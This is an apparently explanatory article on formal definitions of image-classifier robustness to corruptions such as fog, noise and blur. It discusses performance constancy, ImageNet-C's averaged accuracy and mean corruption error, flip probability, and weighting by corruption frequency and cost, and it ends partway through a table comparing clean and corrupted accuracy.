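# Formal definitions of robustness to image corruptions

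## What a definition of corruption robustness has to settle

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "stop sign" or "pedestrian". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn the task from large collections of labelled photographs. The pictures they receive in use are often worse than those photographs because of fog, camera shake, sensor grain in poor light, or file compression. A corruption is a change of this kind, which arises or could arise without regard to the classifier. Corruption robustness is, loosely, the ability to keep labelling pictures correctly despite corruptions. Adversarial robustness instead concerns the worst change that someone could choose against the classifier within a fixed limit.

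Drenkow, Sani and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision*, report that accuracy is often as much as 30 to 40% lower on naturally degraded images than on clean ones. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, describe a model for diagnosing a diabetic eye disease that performed as well as certified ophthalmologists during training. In a clinical field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the retinal photographs because the lighting was poor. Researchers have built benchmarks to measure such drops in accuracy. The best known is ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. They have done much less to settle what a classifier must do to count as robust.

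### Basic notation

Write $f$ for the classifier, $x$ for an image and $y$ for its right label. Pairs $(x, y)$ come from a data distribution $D$, which fixes how often each sort of picture turns up together with each label. Clean accuracy is the probability that the classifier labels an uncorrupted image correctly:

$$A = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(x) = y]$$

In practice people estimate it as the share of correct answers on a test set. A corruption is a function $c$ that takes an image and returns an altered one. Most corruptions also have a severity, such as the thickness of the fog or the strength of the noise, and $c_s$ stands for the corruption at severity $s$. Corrupted accuracy is then

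$$A_c = P_{(x,y)\sim D}\,[f(c(x)) = y]$$

When a corruption involves randomness, as noise does, the probability is also taken over the random draw. Recent papers formulate the problem in much this way, including *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) and *REOBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that interpret Earth observation images.

The second formula replaces the image $x$ with $c(x)$ but keeps the label $y$, so it assumes that the corruption doesn't change the correct answer. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) assumes this for common corruptions such as blur and noise, which it calls "safe" because they preserve the true label even when they change the pixel values a lot. *Know What You do not Know* (2025), a study of models that process images and text together, is more cautious. It excludes zoom blur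 and motion blur because they may change the meaning of a picture, but keeps defocus blur, which it does not consider ambiguous in this way.

A corruption is valid if the original label is still correct for the corrupted image, and it is fair to require a classifier to keep its answer only under valid corruptions. Calling a whole type of corruption valid or invalid is probably too coarse. A dog is still recognisable under slight motion blur, but Drenkow and colleagues point out that heavy noise or blurring can make an image unrecognisable even to people. A changed answer is then no longer clearly the classifier's mistake.

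### Three readings of performance constancy

Drenkow and colleagues found that most of the studies they reviewed assume a model should not lose performance when its inputs are corrupted. They call this the performance constancy assumption, and it can be read in at least three ways.

Read as equal accuracy, it requires $A_c = A$. The classifier must get as many images right in fog as in clear weather, though not necessarily the same ones. A stricter reading looks at individual images and requires $f(c(x)) = f(x)$: whatever label the classifier gave to the clean picture, right or wrong, it must give again. This is prediction constancy. The loosest reading allows some loss, up to a tolerance $\tau$ that somebody has stated:

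$$A - A_c \le \tau$$

If a classifier predicts the same class for every image before and after corruption, and the corruption doesn't change the correct labels, then its accuracy stays the same because it gets the same images right. Equal accuracy in turn implies that the drop in accuracy is within any tolerance of zero or more. Neither implication holds in reverse.

A tolerance is more practical than strict equality. Drenkow and colleagues found no method with constant or even nearly constant performance over all corruptions and severities, so every method they examined would fail a test that required equal accuracy throughout. Chance also affects the measured accuracies. If fog changes ten answers on a 100-image test set, five from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the difference between the clean and foggy accuracies has a standard error of about three percentage points, so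 whether a model met a one-point tolerance would depend mostly on chance.

A classifier can satisfy all three readings and still be useless. For example, one that answers "cat" to every picture, on data where one picture in ten shows a cat, has 10% accuracy on clean images and 10% in fog, and its answer never changes. Freiesleben and Grote deal with this by treating robustness as presupposing good performance under training conditions and going beyond it. A definition must either build in that requirement or require clean accuracy to be reported next to the robustness score.

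### How accuracy can stay the same while predictions change

The gap between equal accuracy and equal predictions has an exact form. Every test image falls into one of four groups: right before and after corruption, right before and wrong after, wrong before and right after, or wrong both times. Clean accuracy adds up the groups that were right before:

$$A = P(\text{right, right}) + P(\text{right, wrong})$$

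Corrupted accuracy adds up the groups that are right afterwards:

$$A_c = P(\text{right, right}) + P(\text{wrong, right})$$

Solving the first equation for $P(\text{right, right})$ and putting the result into the second gives

$$A_c = A - P(\text{right becomes wrong}) + P(\text{wrong becomes right})$$

Suppose a classifier labels 90 out of 100 clean images correctly. Fog then makes five of its right answers wrong and five of its wrong answers right, and leaves the other five wrong answers unchanged.

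| | Right in fog | Wrong in fog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the clean image | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Wrong on the clean image | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a classifier labels 90 of 100 clean images correctly, and fog makes five of its correct predictions wrong and five of its wrong predictions right. Its accuracy on the foggy images is 90 − 5 + 5 = 90 out of 100, the same as on the clean ones, but ten predictions have changed. The classifier is perfectly robust to fog if robustness means unchanged accuracy, but fails on one image in ten if it means unchanged predictions.

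More predictions could change without changing this figure. With 90% accuracy before and after, up to 20 of the 100 predictions could differ, if the classifier lost ten right answers and gained ten. At 50% accuracy before and after, all 100 could differ. The identity also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. If fog turns a wrong "cat" into a wrong "fox", the prediction changes but accuracy stays the same.

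*REOBench* measures robustness by the expected drop, which is clean accuracy minus average corrupted accuracy, and treats a smaller drop as greater robustness. By the identity, that drop is the expected share of answers lost minus the expected share gained. The classifier in the table therefore has a drop of zero, as it would if fog had changed none of its answers. That is acceptable to someone who cares only how many images are classified correctly, but less so to someone who wants the same object to get the same label from one hour to the next. The problem also arises outside images. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), which concerns irrelevant context added to a task, claims in its subtitle that aggregate accuracy hides prediction flips.

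Clean accuracy limits how many correct answers a classifier can lose or gain under corruption, but it does not determine how many it will. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) tested two standard networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, under six corruptions. ResNet-18 reached 90.68% accuracy on clean images and scored substantially lower under the corruptions. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but not consistently more robust. Two networks on one dataset cannot support a general rule, but they show that a ranking by clean accuracy need not hold under corruption.

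### What a robustness claim has to name

The best-known official definition of robustness is very broad. It comes from a series on neural networks by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC), which write technical standards jointly. *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021) defines robustness as the ability of an AI system to "maintain its level of performance under any circumstances". According to a note, the circumstances can include hardware failure as well as changes in the input data.

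No image classifier meets this definition if it is taken literally, since enough noise will make any classifier fail. A page later, the same document takes a more workable approach, raising the questions of how robust a system has to be and which robustness properties are of interest. Freiesleben and Grote's account lists the missing details that these questions call for.

Freiesleben and Grote are philosophers of science who wanted one concept to cover the many uses of the word in machine learning. On their account a claim of robustness has four parts. The target is the thing that must stay stable, and the modifier is the thing that changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the tolerance is how far the target may move. A target $T$ is robust to a modifier $M$ if no change within the domain moves it further than the tolerance. In symbols, with $R$ for the domain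 and $\alpha$ for the tolerance:

$$d(T,\; T \mid do(M) = m) \le \alpha \quad \text{for all } m \in R$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two states of the target. The expression $do(M) = m$, from the theory of causation, means that someone sets the modifier to $m$ instead of waiting for that value to occur.

The readings of performance constancy are special cases, each with its own choice of target, modifier, domain and tolerance. If the target is the classifier's accuracy, the modifier is the weather in the picture, the domain is fog up to a stated thickness, and the tolerance is two percentage points, the definition gives a claim that a test could refute. Prediction constancy is the case where the target is the classifier's label for a single image, the distance is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 if it changes, and the tolerance is zero.

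If the distance $d$ in the formula is the absolute difference in accuracy, a classifier that gets three points better in fog violates a two-point tolerance. The one-sided inequality $A - A_c \le \tau$ avoids this by limiting only drops in accuracy. The phrase "for all" means that the classifier must meet the tolerance on each corruption separately. If accuracy doesn't drop in fog but drops by ten points under noise, the average drop of five points is within a tolerance of six, but the classifier still fails the formula because of the drop under noise.

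A definition has to specify its domain as carefully as its tolerance, because a classifier cannot always keep its predictions constant under corruption and still be accurate. Suppose a blur is so strong that it turns a handwritten 2 and a handwritten 3 into the same grey smear. The classifier gives the smear a single label, so its prediction can stay constant for both digits only if it labels the clean 2 and the clean 3 alike, which means it misclassifies at least one of them.

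Small changes can lead to the same problem. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, takes up Freiesleben and Grote's account and proves that if a classifier must treat all sufficiently similar images alike, a behaviour can satisfy this requirement only if the classifier shows it on every input or on none. The proof assumes that any realistic image can be morphed into any other through a series of realistic images. The path from a 2 to a 3 can then be divided into steps so short that neighbouring images count as similar. If the classifier calls the first image a 2, it must call the next one a 2, and so on until it calls the 3 a 2.

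The theorem is a reason not to require constant predictions over an unlimited domain. It does not rule out constant predictions under, say, light fog, because it assumes a fixed standard of similarity and a connected space of realistic images, and ordinary corruptions need not link every image to every other. Hornischer considers letting the range of protected changes vary from image to image but finds this too weak. He regards a probabilistic version as a promising start.

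Part 3 of the ISO/IEC series, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), has since moved towards stating these details. It repeats the broad definition but requires the developer to specify the perturbations (changes to the input) that the system should withstand. It also uses a separate term, stability, for output that does not vary under specified perturbations. Part 3 was a draft for comment in December 2025, and its text may have changed.

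One of the draft's methods compares performance in expected and unexpected conditions, and another counts the share of individual test cases that fail. In both, the system passes if the result is below a threshold fixed in advance. With a threshold of 5%, the classifier passes the first test on the foggy images in the table, because its accuracy does not drop. If a changed label counts as a failure, the second method tests stability, and the classifier fails because 10% of its labels change. Both results are correct, since the first method measures the change in overall accuracy and the second measures how often individual labels change.

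### The review's finding and its seven questions

Drenkow and colleagues reviewed the literature to check how often researchers spell any of this out. They followed PRISMA, a set of reporting guidelines for systematic reviews, and searched Compendex, a database of engineering literature, for work from January 2012 to July 2021. They ran one search that combined terms for robustness, computer vision and deep learning, and a narrower search of the leading conferences without the computer vision terms. After screening titles and abstracts and then reading full texts, they kept 53 studies that proposed or evaluated a way of making deep networks robust on vision tasks, excluding work solely about adversarial attacks.

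The reviewers found that formal mathematical definitions were "largely absent" from the studies, which mostly reported measurements instead. Of the studies on image classification, 28 used standard accuracy and seven used the mean corruption error that comes with ImageNet-C. The reviewers regard such metrics as a foundation, but not as a substitute for a definition. They also complain that authors confuse corruption robustness with adversarial robustness and with robustness to distribution shift, a real change in the distribution of images or labels. To remedy this, they propose a causal model that treats corruptions as rare cases within an unchanged distribution. The confusion persists in the 2025 ISO/IEC draft, which gives reduced image clarity as an example of distribution shift.

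The finding has limits, most of which the reviewers state themselves. They relied on one database and left out preprints that had not been peer reviewed, although much of the field's work is published that way. The count also does not cover papers after July 2021, and some newer ones, including *REOBench*, do give a formula. Still, independent work supports the general complaint. Freiesleben and Grote looked for "robustness" in the indexes of three influential machine learning textbooks and did not find it. A later paper on shifts in input data, *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, objects that measuring robustness through accuracy still lacks a theoretical justification.

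Drenkow and colleagues list seven questions that the partial definitions in the literature leave open. In plain words, and with likelihood turning up twice, they are:

1. In which real-world conditions should performance stay constant? A camera system that works only in daylight may owe nobody an answer about darkness.
2. Which corruptions are valid, so that constancy is a fair demand? The disagreement over motion blur is a dispute about this.
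3. How do severity and likelihood matter? Between a faint haze and an unrecognisable picture, a definition has to say what it expects.
4. How far should clean accuracy influence the verdict? One classifier falls from 90% to 80% in fog, another from 75% to 74%. The first is still the better one to use in fog, and the second is the more constant.
5. What part do the training and test data play? In 18 of the reviewed studies the classifier had already met corruptions during training.
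6. How likely is the corruption, and what should its likelihood do to the score? The metrics in the review weight all conditions equally, and *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* concedes that nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world.
7. How should a robustness test take account of what happens after a mistake? A classifier that confuses two breeds of dog in fog and one that misses a stop sign can show the same drop in accuracy.

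## Average accuracy over a set of corruptions: ImageNet-C

The formal definition that Drenkow and colleagues considered most relevant comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced ImageNet-C. It starts from a set of corruptions $C$ and gives each corruption $c$ a probability $P_C(c)$, intended to approximate how often that corruption occurs in the real world. Corruption robustness is then

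$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(c(x)) = y)\big]$$

The inner probability is the corrupted accuracy $A_c$ defined earlier. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an expectation, an average in which each corruption counts in proportion to its probability. For a finite list of corruptions it is a weighted sum:

$$\sum_{c} P_C(c)\,A_c$$

Suppose 70% of the corrupted pictures from a camera are foggy and 30% are noisy. A classifier that correctly labels 80% of the foggy pictures and 60% of the noisy ones has a robustness of 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 60% = 74%.

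Unlike performance constancy, this definition does not compare performance on corrupted images with performance on clean ones. It gives a score but no threshold for calling a classifier robust. A classifier that labels every image a cat scores low, since the score counts correct answers. Because the score is an average, high accuracy in fog can offset low accuracy under noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this average with adversarial robustness, which measures the worst case.

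The formula also treats the corruption and the image as independent, so a photograph of a kitchen is as likely to get fog as a photograph of a mountain. In real photographs, the likelihood of fog depends on the scene.

### How ImageNet-C fills in the probabilities

Hendrycks and Dietterich designed 15 types of corruption, in four groups, that they regarded as common. They applied these by algorithm to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. The benchmark gives each type the same weight, and they did not measure how often the corruptions occur.

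| Group | Types | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | 20.0% |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | 26.7% |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness | 26.7% |
| Digital | contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | 26.7% |

Most of the corruption types have physical causes. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light, shot noise comes from the discrete nature of light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. Elastic transformation stretches or shrinks small regions of the image. Each type has five levels of severity, which makes 75 corruptions. Some types also vary at random within a level; the fog pattern, for example, differs from image to image. The images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage.

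With equal weights the expectation becomes a plain average, where $A_{t,s}$ is the accuracy on type $t$ at severity $s$:

$$\frac{1}{75}\sum_{t=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5} A_{t,s}$$

Average accuracy on ImageNet-C estimates real-world performance only if all 75 corruptions are equally common where the classifier is used, or if the classifier's accuracy does not vary between the corruptions that the benchmark over-represents and those it under-represents. Drenkow and colleagues object that natural phenomena differ widely in frequency and consequences.

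Changing the list of corruptions also changes the weights. Yi, Yang and colleagues did this deliberately for video in *Benchmarking the Robustness of Spatial-Temporal Models Against Corruptions* (2021). They define robustness by the same kind of expectation, but they reduced the proportion of noise and blur and added corruptions such as rain and lost data packets to come closer to nature. Noise and blur make up seven of the 15 types in ImageNet-C but only two of their 12. They still average the 12 equally, and they cite no measured frequencies for the new mix. *SwordBench* (2026) leaves out severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object, which gives a fifth of the benchmark a weight of zero.

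### Mean corruption error

The main score of ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE) rather than a plain average. Some corruptions are harder than others. Fog, for instance, hides an object's class more often than a change in brightness does. To allow for this, Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each classifier's errors with those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012.

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption type $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error for one type is a ratio of two sums:

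$$CE^f_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 types. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by construction.

A hypothetical classifier has error rates of 40, 50, 60, 75 and 85% at the five severities of fog, which add up to 310. AlexNet's average error in fog is 81.9%, so its five error rates add up to 409.5, and the classifier's corruption error for fog is 310 / 409.5 = 75.7%. Under brightness changes, the classifier's error rates are 25, 27, 30, 35 and 43%, which add up to 160. AlexNet's average error there is 56.5%, so its error rates add up to 282.5, and the classifier's corruption error is 160 / 282.5 = 56.6%. The mCE over these two corruption types is (75.7 + 56.6) / 2, or about 66.2%, while the classifier's average error rate is only 47%.

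The same gap appears with real networks. ResNet-50, for example, had an mCE of 76.7%. Multiplying its published ratio for each corruption type by AlexNet's error on that type gives an average error of about 61%, or an average corrupted accuracy of about 39%. This 39% estimates the expectation under equal weights. Subtracting the mCE from 100% gives 23%, which does not correspond to any probability. An mCE can also exceed 100%, as it did for the small network SqueezeNet, at 104.4%.

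Rewriting the mCE shows what the division does. If $\bar E_c$ is the average error over the five severities, then

$$\text{mCE} = \sum_{c} \frac{1}{15\,\bar E^{\text{AlexNet}}_c}\;\bar E^f_c$$

So the mCE is a weighted sum of error rates, with more weight on the corruption types where AlexNet made fewer errors. AlexNet misclassified 56.5% of images under brightness changes and 92.3% under impulse noise, so one percentage point of error under brightness counts about 1.6 times as much as one under impulse noise. If the weights are rescaled to add up to 100%, brightness has 9.1% and impulse noise 5.6%, compared with 6.7% each under equal weighting. These weights are based on the error rates of a network from 2012, not on how often either corruption occurs in real photographs.

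They can also change which classifier ranks higher. Suppose one classifier gets 30% of images wrong under brightness changes and 80% under impulse noise, while a second gets 38% and 70% wrong. The second has the lower average error, 54% against 55%, but its mCE over the two types is higher, 71.5% against 69.9%, because its extra mistakes are on brightness, where AlexNet made fewer mistakes. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (2026) correctly points out that a shared reference model does not alter the order of models on any individual corruption, but this does not hold for the average.

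The distortion disappears if the reference model has the same error rate on every corruption type. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. With that baseline, the mCE is the average error, and subtracting it from 100% estimates the expectation under equal weights.

Later papers use different reference networks and sets of corruptions, so scores with the same name are often not comparable. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* divides by the errors of a ResNet18 and averages over 19 corruption types, the original 15 plus four more. *uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark for handwritten Tamil characters, divides by the errors of VGG16-BN. Its scores range from 0.75 for the best network to 1.85 for the worst, although the worst has a clean accuracy above 97%. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the mCE to models that answer questions about images, with 49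 corruption types and a third reference. It uses the mCE to rank models and other measures, such as the largest drop in accuracy, to judge the risk of deploying them.

Drenkow and colleagues print the mCE as a sum of 75 ratios, one for each corruption type and severity, without dividing by the number of types. By that formula, AlexNet would score 75 instead of 1. Averaging the 75 ratios would correct the scale but still give different results. If a classifier has a 20% error rate where AlexNet has 40%, and 90% where AlexNet has 95%, the ratio of sums is 110 / 135 = 81.5%, while the average of the two ratios is 72.4%.

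### Perturbation robustness and the flip probability

Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a second property, perturbation robustness, for changes too small to do much damage:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\big[P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(\varepsilon(x)) = f(x))\big]$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a small change drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$. The comparison inside the brackets does not use the correct label $y$, so the formula measures prediction constancy, averaged over images and changes.

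To measure it they made ImageNet-P, which contains short sequences of more than 30 frames. Each starts from an ImageNet photograph and changes it a little at a time, for example by sliding the picture sideways by one pixel per frame. There are ten kinds of change, including noise, blur, snow, rotation and scaling. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames each, the flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted label changes:

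$$FP^f = \frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x^{(i)}_j)\neq f(x^{(i)}_{j-1})\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Noise frames do not build on one another, so each is compared with the clean first frame instead of its neighbour.

Flip probability depends on whether each frame is compared with the previous frame or with the first. If a classifier labels five frames cat, cat, fox, fox, fox, the label changes at one of the four steps between consecutive frames, so the flip probability is 25%. Three of the four later labels differ from the first, so comparing with the first frame gives 75%. Comparing consecutive frames is sensitive to flicker but counts a lasting change of label only once.

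In 2019, ResNet-18 had a flip probability of 15.6% on sequences that gradually rescale the picture, so its answer changed at roughly every sixth step although the scene stayed the same. To summarise the ten kinds of change, Hendrycks and Dietterich again divide each flip probability by AlexNet's and average the results, which gives the mean flip rate. Like the mCE, the mean flip rate cannot be read as a probability.

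In their results, ResNet-18 was more accurate than VGG-19 on corrupted images (mCE of 84.7% against 88.9%) but less stable under slight changes (mean flip rate of 72.8% against 66.9%). *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) also reports label flip probability alongside accuracy when it evaluates models for specialised domains.

### Scores from 2019 and since

In the original paper, whose scores are now outdated, the mCE fell from 100% for AlexNet to 76.7% for ResNet-50 and 62.2% for the much larger ResNeXt-101. Hendrycks and Dietterich used a relative version of the mCE to argue that most of the improvement between AlexNet and ResNet came from better accuracy in general.

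More recent papers often report plain accuracy. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text, on the 15 corruption types of ImageNet-C. CLIP averages 25.7%. Two methods that adapt it during testing, TDA and the paper's own PTA, average 25.8% and 26.3%. Accuracy on ImageNet-C depends heavily on model size and on which severities are averaged, so these three averages are comparable with one another but not with ResNet-50's 39%.

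Scores are much higher on smaller images. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* reports 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.86% on TinyImageNet-C, which apply similar corruptions to easier datasets, and claims the state of the art on all three. These gains may not transfer to larger images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), an earlier version of their work, found that results on 32-by-32-pixel images, the size used in CIFAR, did not predict robustness on larger ones. CLIP dates from 2021, so these results don't show how the strongest vision models of 2026 would perform on the full ImageNet-C.

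### How likelihood decides a ranking

Suppose classifier A correctly labels 80% of foggy images and 50% of noisy images, while classifier B correctly labels 60% and 68%. Which classifier is more robust on average depends on the proportions of foggy and noisy images.

| Share of fog and noise | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 50% fog, 50% noise | 65.0% | 64.0% |
| 90% fog, 10% noise | 77.0% | 60.8% |
| 10% fog, 90% noise | 53.0% | 67.2% |

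With equal weights, A leads by one point. In a foggy harbour it leads by 16 points, and in a dim warehouse with a noisy sensor it trails by 14. If fog makes up a share $p$ of the corrupted images, A's lead in percentage points is $20p - 18(1-p) = 38p - 18$. A is therefore the better choice when $p$ is above about 0.47.

How likely each corruption is does not matter if one classifier is at least as good as the other on all of them. In 2019, ResNet-50 had a lower error than ResNet-18 on all 15 types, so no weighting of the types could reverse their order. The order of ResNet-18 and VGG-19 does depend on the weights. ResNet-18 was better on 13 types, but VGG-19 was better in fog, at about 39% accuracy against 36%, and slightly better under brightness changes. VGG-19 would therefore have been the better choice for a camera used mostly in fog, despite its worse mCE.

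The same is true of the 2026 results for CLIP. PTA has the best overall average, but TDA is more accurate on the four weather types, averaging 40.8% to PTA's 39.9%. On the three noise types, PTA averages 14.0% and TDA 10.8%.

### Severity and cost as weights

A classifier's average accuracy depends on how often each combination of corruption type and severity occurs. The frequencies of the types and of the severities, taken separately, don't determine this. Suppose half of all corrupted images are foggy and half noisy, and half are lightly corrupted and half heavily. A classifier scores 90% under light corruption of either type, 70% under heavy noise and 20% in heavy fog. If all the fog is light and all the noise heavy, it averages 80%. If all the fog is heavy and all the noise light, it averages 55%.

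Mistakes also differ in what they cost. Let $q(t,s)$ be the joint probability of type $t$ at severity $s$, and let $\ell_{t,s}(\hat y, y)$ be the cost of answering $\hat y$ under those conditions when the right label is $y$, with a cost of zero for a correct answer. The expected cost of using the classifier is

$$R(f) = \sum_{t,s} q(t,s)\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{t,s}}\big[\ell_{t,s}\big(f(c_{t,s}(x)),\,y\big)\big]$$

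Writing $D_{t,s}$ instead of $D$ lets the scenes vary with the conditions, so that fog can appear in images of roads but not of kitchens. Clean images can be included in the sum as another corruption type that leaves the image unchanged. The expected cost reduces to ImageNet-C's plain average error rate when the scenes are the same under all conditions, every $q(t,s)$ is 1/75, and every mistake has a cost of 1.

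When some mistakes do more harm than others, a rare condition can outweigh all the others. For example, a car might read road signs by camera, with light noise in 98% of its corrupted images and dense fog in the other 2%. A mistake does 1 unit of harm under light noise, where the driver can also see the sign, and 100 units in dense fog, where the driver cannot.

| | Classifier F | Classifier G |
|---|---|---|
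| Accuracy under light noise | 98% | 95% |
| Accuracy in dense fog | 60% | 90% |
| Expected accuracy | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| Cost from noise | 0.98 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.020 | 0.98 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.049 |
| Cost from fog | 0.02 × 0.40 × 100 = 0.800 | 0.02 × 0.10 × 100 = 0.200 |
| Expected cost per image | 0.820 | 0.249 |

F is right more often than G, but its expected loss is more than three times as high. Dense fog accounts for 2% of the images and almost 98% of F's expected loss. The figure of 100 is made up, but G has the lower expected loss once a mistake in dense fog is about five times as bad as one under light noise.

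### Estimating how often corruptions occur

Software engineers have a name for the missing distribution. An operational profile describes how likely a program is to receive each possible input in use. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, brought the idea to image classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells, estimate the probability $\lambda_i$ that the classifier errs on an input from cell $i$, and weight it by the probability $Op_i$ that the next input comes from that cell:

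$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i$$

This is the same kind of weighted sum as Hendrycks and Dietterich's, with cells in place of corruptions and errors in place of correct answers. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, weighting lowered the average error over the cells from 10.7% to 3.7%. On CIFAR-10 it made little difference, lowering the error from 23.8% to 23.4%. In a toy problem with points on a square, weighting raised the estimate from 0.30% to 0.49%, because the classifier tended to make errors where inputs were densest. An unweighted average can therefore be too high or too low. The cells contained small pixel changes around an image, not fog or blur, so these results can't be used to estimate how far off ImageNet-C is.

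The hard part is finding the profile. Zhao and colleagues first assume that the available data represent future use, but warn that this often fails because people tend to collect similar amounts of training data for each category. They suggest fitting the profile to simulations, records from earlier applications or images that arrive during operation, none of which need correct labels. Drenkow and colleagues add that image metadata could help. For corruptions, the task is easier in one respect, because it requires estimating only 75 probabilities rather than a distribution over all possible images. Somebody still has to identify the type and severity of the corruption in each image.

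In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues described testing by operational profile as established practice for conventional software but "still in its infancy" for machine learning. They knew of only two recent papers that did it. The same group argued in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (2021) that testers who ignore the profile are likely to waste effort on failures that rarely occur in use.

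In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) measured how often flaws occurred in 39,181 photographs that blind people had taken with a phone application to learn what was in front of them. Five paid workers looked at each picture, and a flaw counted if at least two of them reported it. Poor framing affected 55.6% of the pictures, blur 41.0% and wrong rotation 17.5%. Only 5.6% were too dark and 5.3% too bright. Many pictures had several flaws.

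ImageNet-C matches this profile only partly. Blurred pictures outnumbered badly lit ones by nearly four to one, which is close to the benchmark's ratio of four blur types to one brightness type. But the most common flaw, an object partly outside the frame, is not among the benchmark's 15 corruption types, and the benchmark applies its corruptions one at a time. The workers also found 14.8% of the pictures unrecognisable, so it would be unfair to count every mistake on such a set against the classifier.

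These flaws have continued to cause errors in newer models. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) shows photographs of household products taken by blind and low-vision people, which have blur, bad framing and rotation, often in combination. Sighted people can recognise the products, but none of the four models in the study, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, identified them fully and accurately. The photographs are examples, so they don't give a failure rate, and stronger models have appeared since.

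Correct frequencies would not be enough if the artificial corruptions behaved differently from real ones. The evidence on this is mixed. Yi and colleagues cite one study in which robustness to synthetic corruptions did not imply robustness to other naturally occurring changes, and another that argues that methods which help on ImageNet-C also help on real blurry photographs.

### The case for equal weights

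The usual defence of equal weights is that they are neutral when nobody knows how often each corruption occurs. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*, for example, repeats the 2019 definition and measures it by plain averaging. There is also a good practical reason for equal weights, since any others would suit some users and not others, and researchers free to choose their own could pick those that favour their method. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted a common benchmark partly to prevent such cherry-picking.

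Fixed weights prevent it even if they are unequal. Equal weights are less neutral than they look, because they depend on how someone has divided the corruptions into types. ImageNet-C has three types of noise, which together make up 20% of the score. If they counted as a single type, noise would make up about 7.7%. If each of the four groups of corruptions counted equally, noise would make up 25%.

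In the CLIP results, the ranking depends on whether corruption types or groups are weighted equally. With equal weight for each of the 15 types, TDA has an average accuracy of 25.8% and unmodified CLIP has 25.7%. With equal weight for each of the four groups, CLIP has 25.0% and TDA has 24.8%. Both differences are so small that the two methods are practically level.

Equal weights are therefore defensible as a convention for comparing methods, provided that nobody reads the result as a failure rate in use. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) takes unweighted averages over 19 corruptions at five severities, but states that its experiments concern diagnostic patterns and not the prevalence of failures, because its questions over-represent cases that respond to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich make a stronger claim, that ImageNet-C shows which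 classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications. Unless one classifier is better under every condition, supporting that claim requires knowing how often each corruption occurs in the application and how serious the resulting errors are.

A benchmark can let its users choose the weights by publishing the separate accuracies as well as the average. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this for the 15 corruption types, so readers can see that VGG-19 did better than ResNet-18 in fog. However, their tables combine the five severity levels of each type, so readers cannot give light fog more weight than dense fog.

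## Adjusting for accuracy on clean images

Average corrupted accuracy does not adjust for clean accuracy, however it is weighted. Whether that is a fault depends on whether robustness means labelling many corrupted images correctly or losing little accuracy when images are corrupted.

Suppose three classifiers sort pictures into ten equally common classes. Classifier A correctly labels 95% of clean images and 70% of corrupted ones. For classifier B, the figures are 60% and 57%. Classifier C gives every image the same label, so it is correct on 10% of both clean and corrupted images.

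| | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Absolute drop | Corrupted / clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 70% | 25 points | 0.74 |
| B | 60% | 57% | 3 points | 0.95 |
| Always the same label | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 1.00 |

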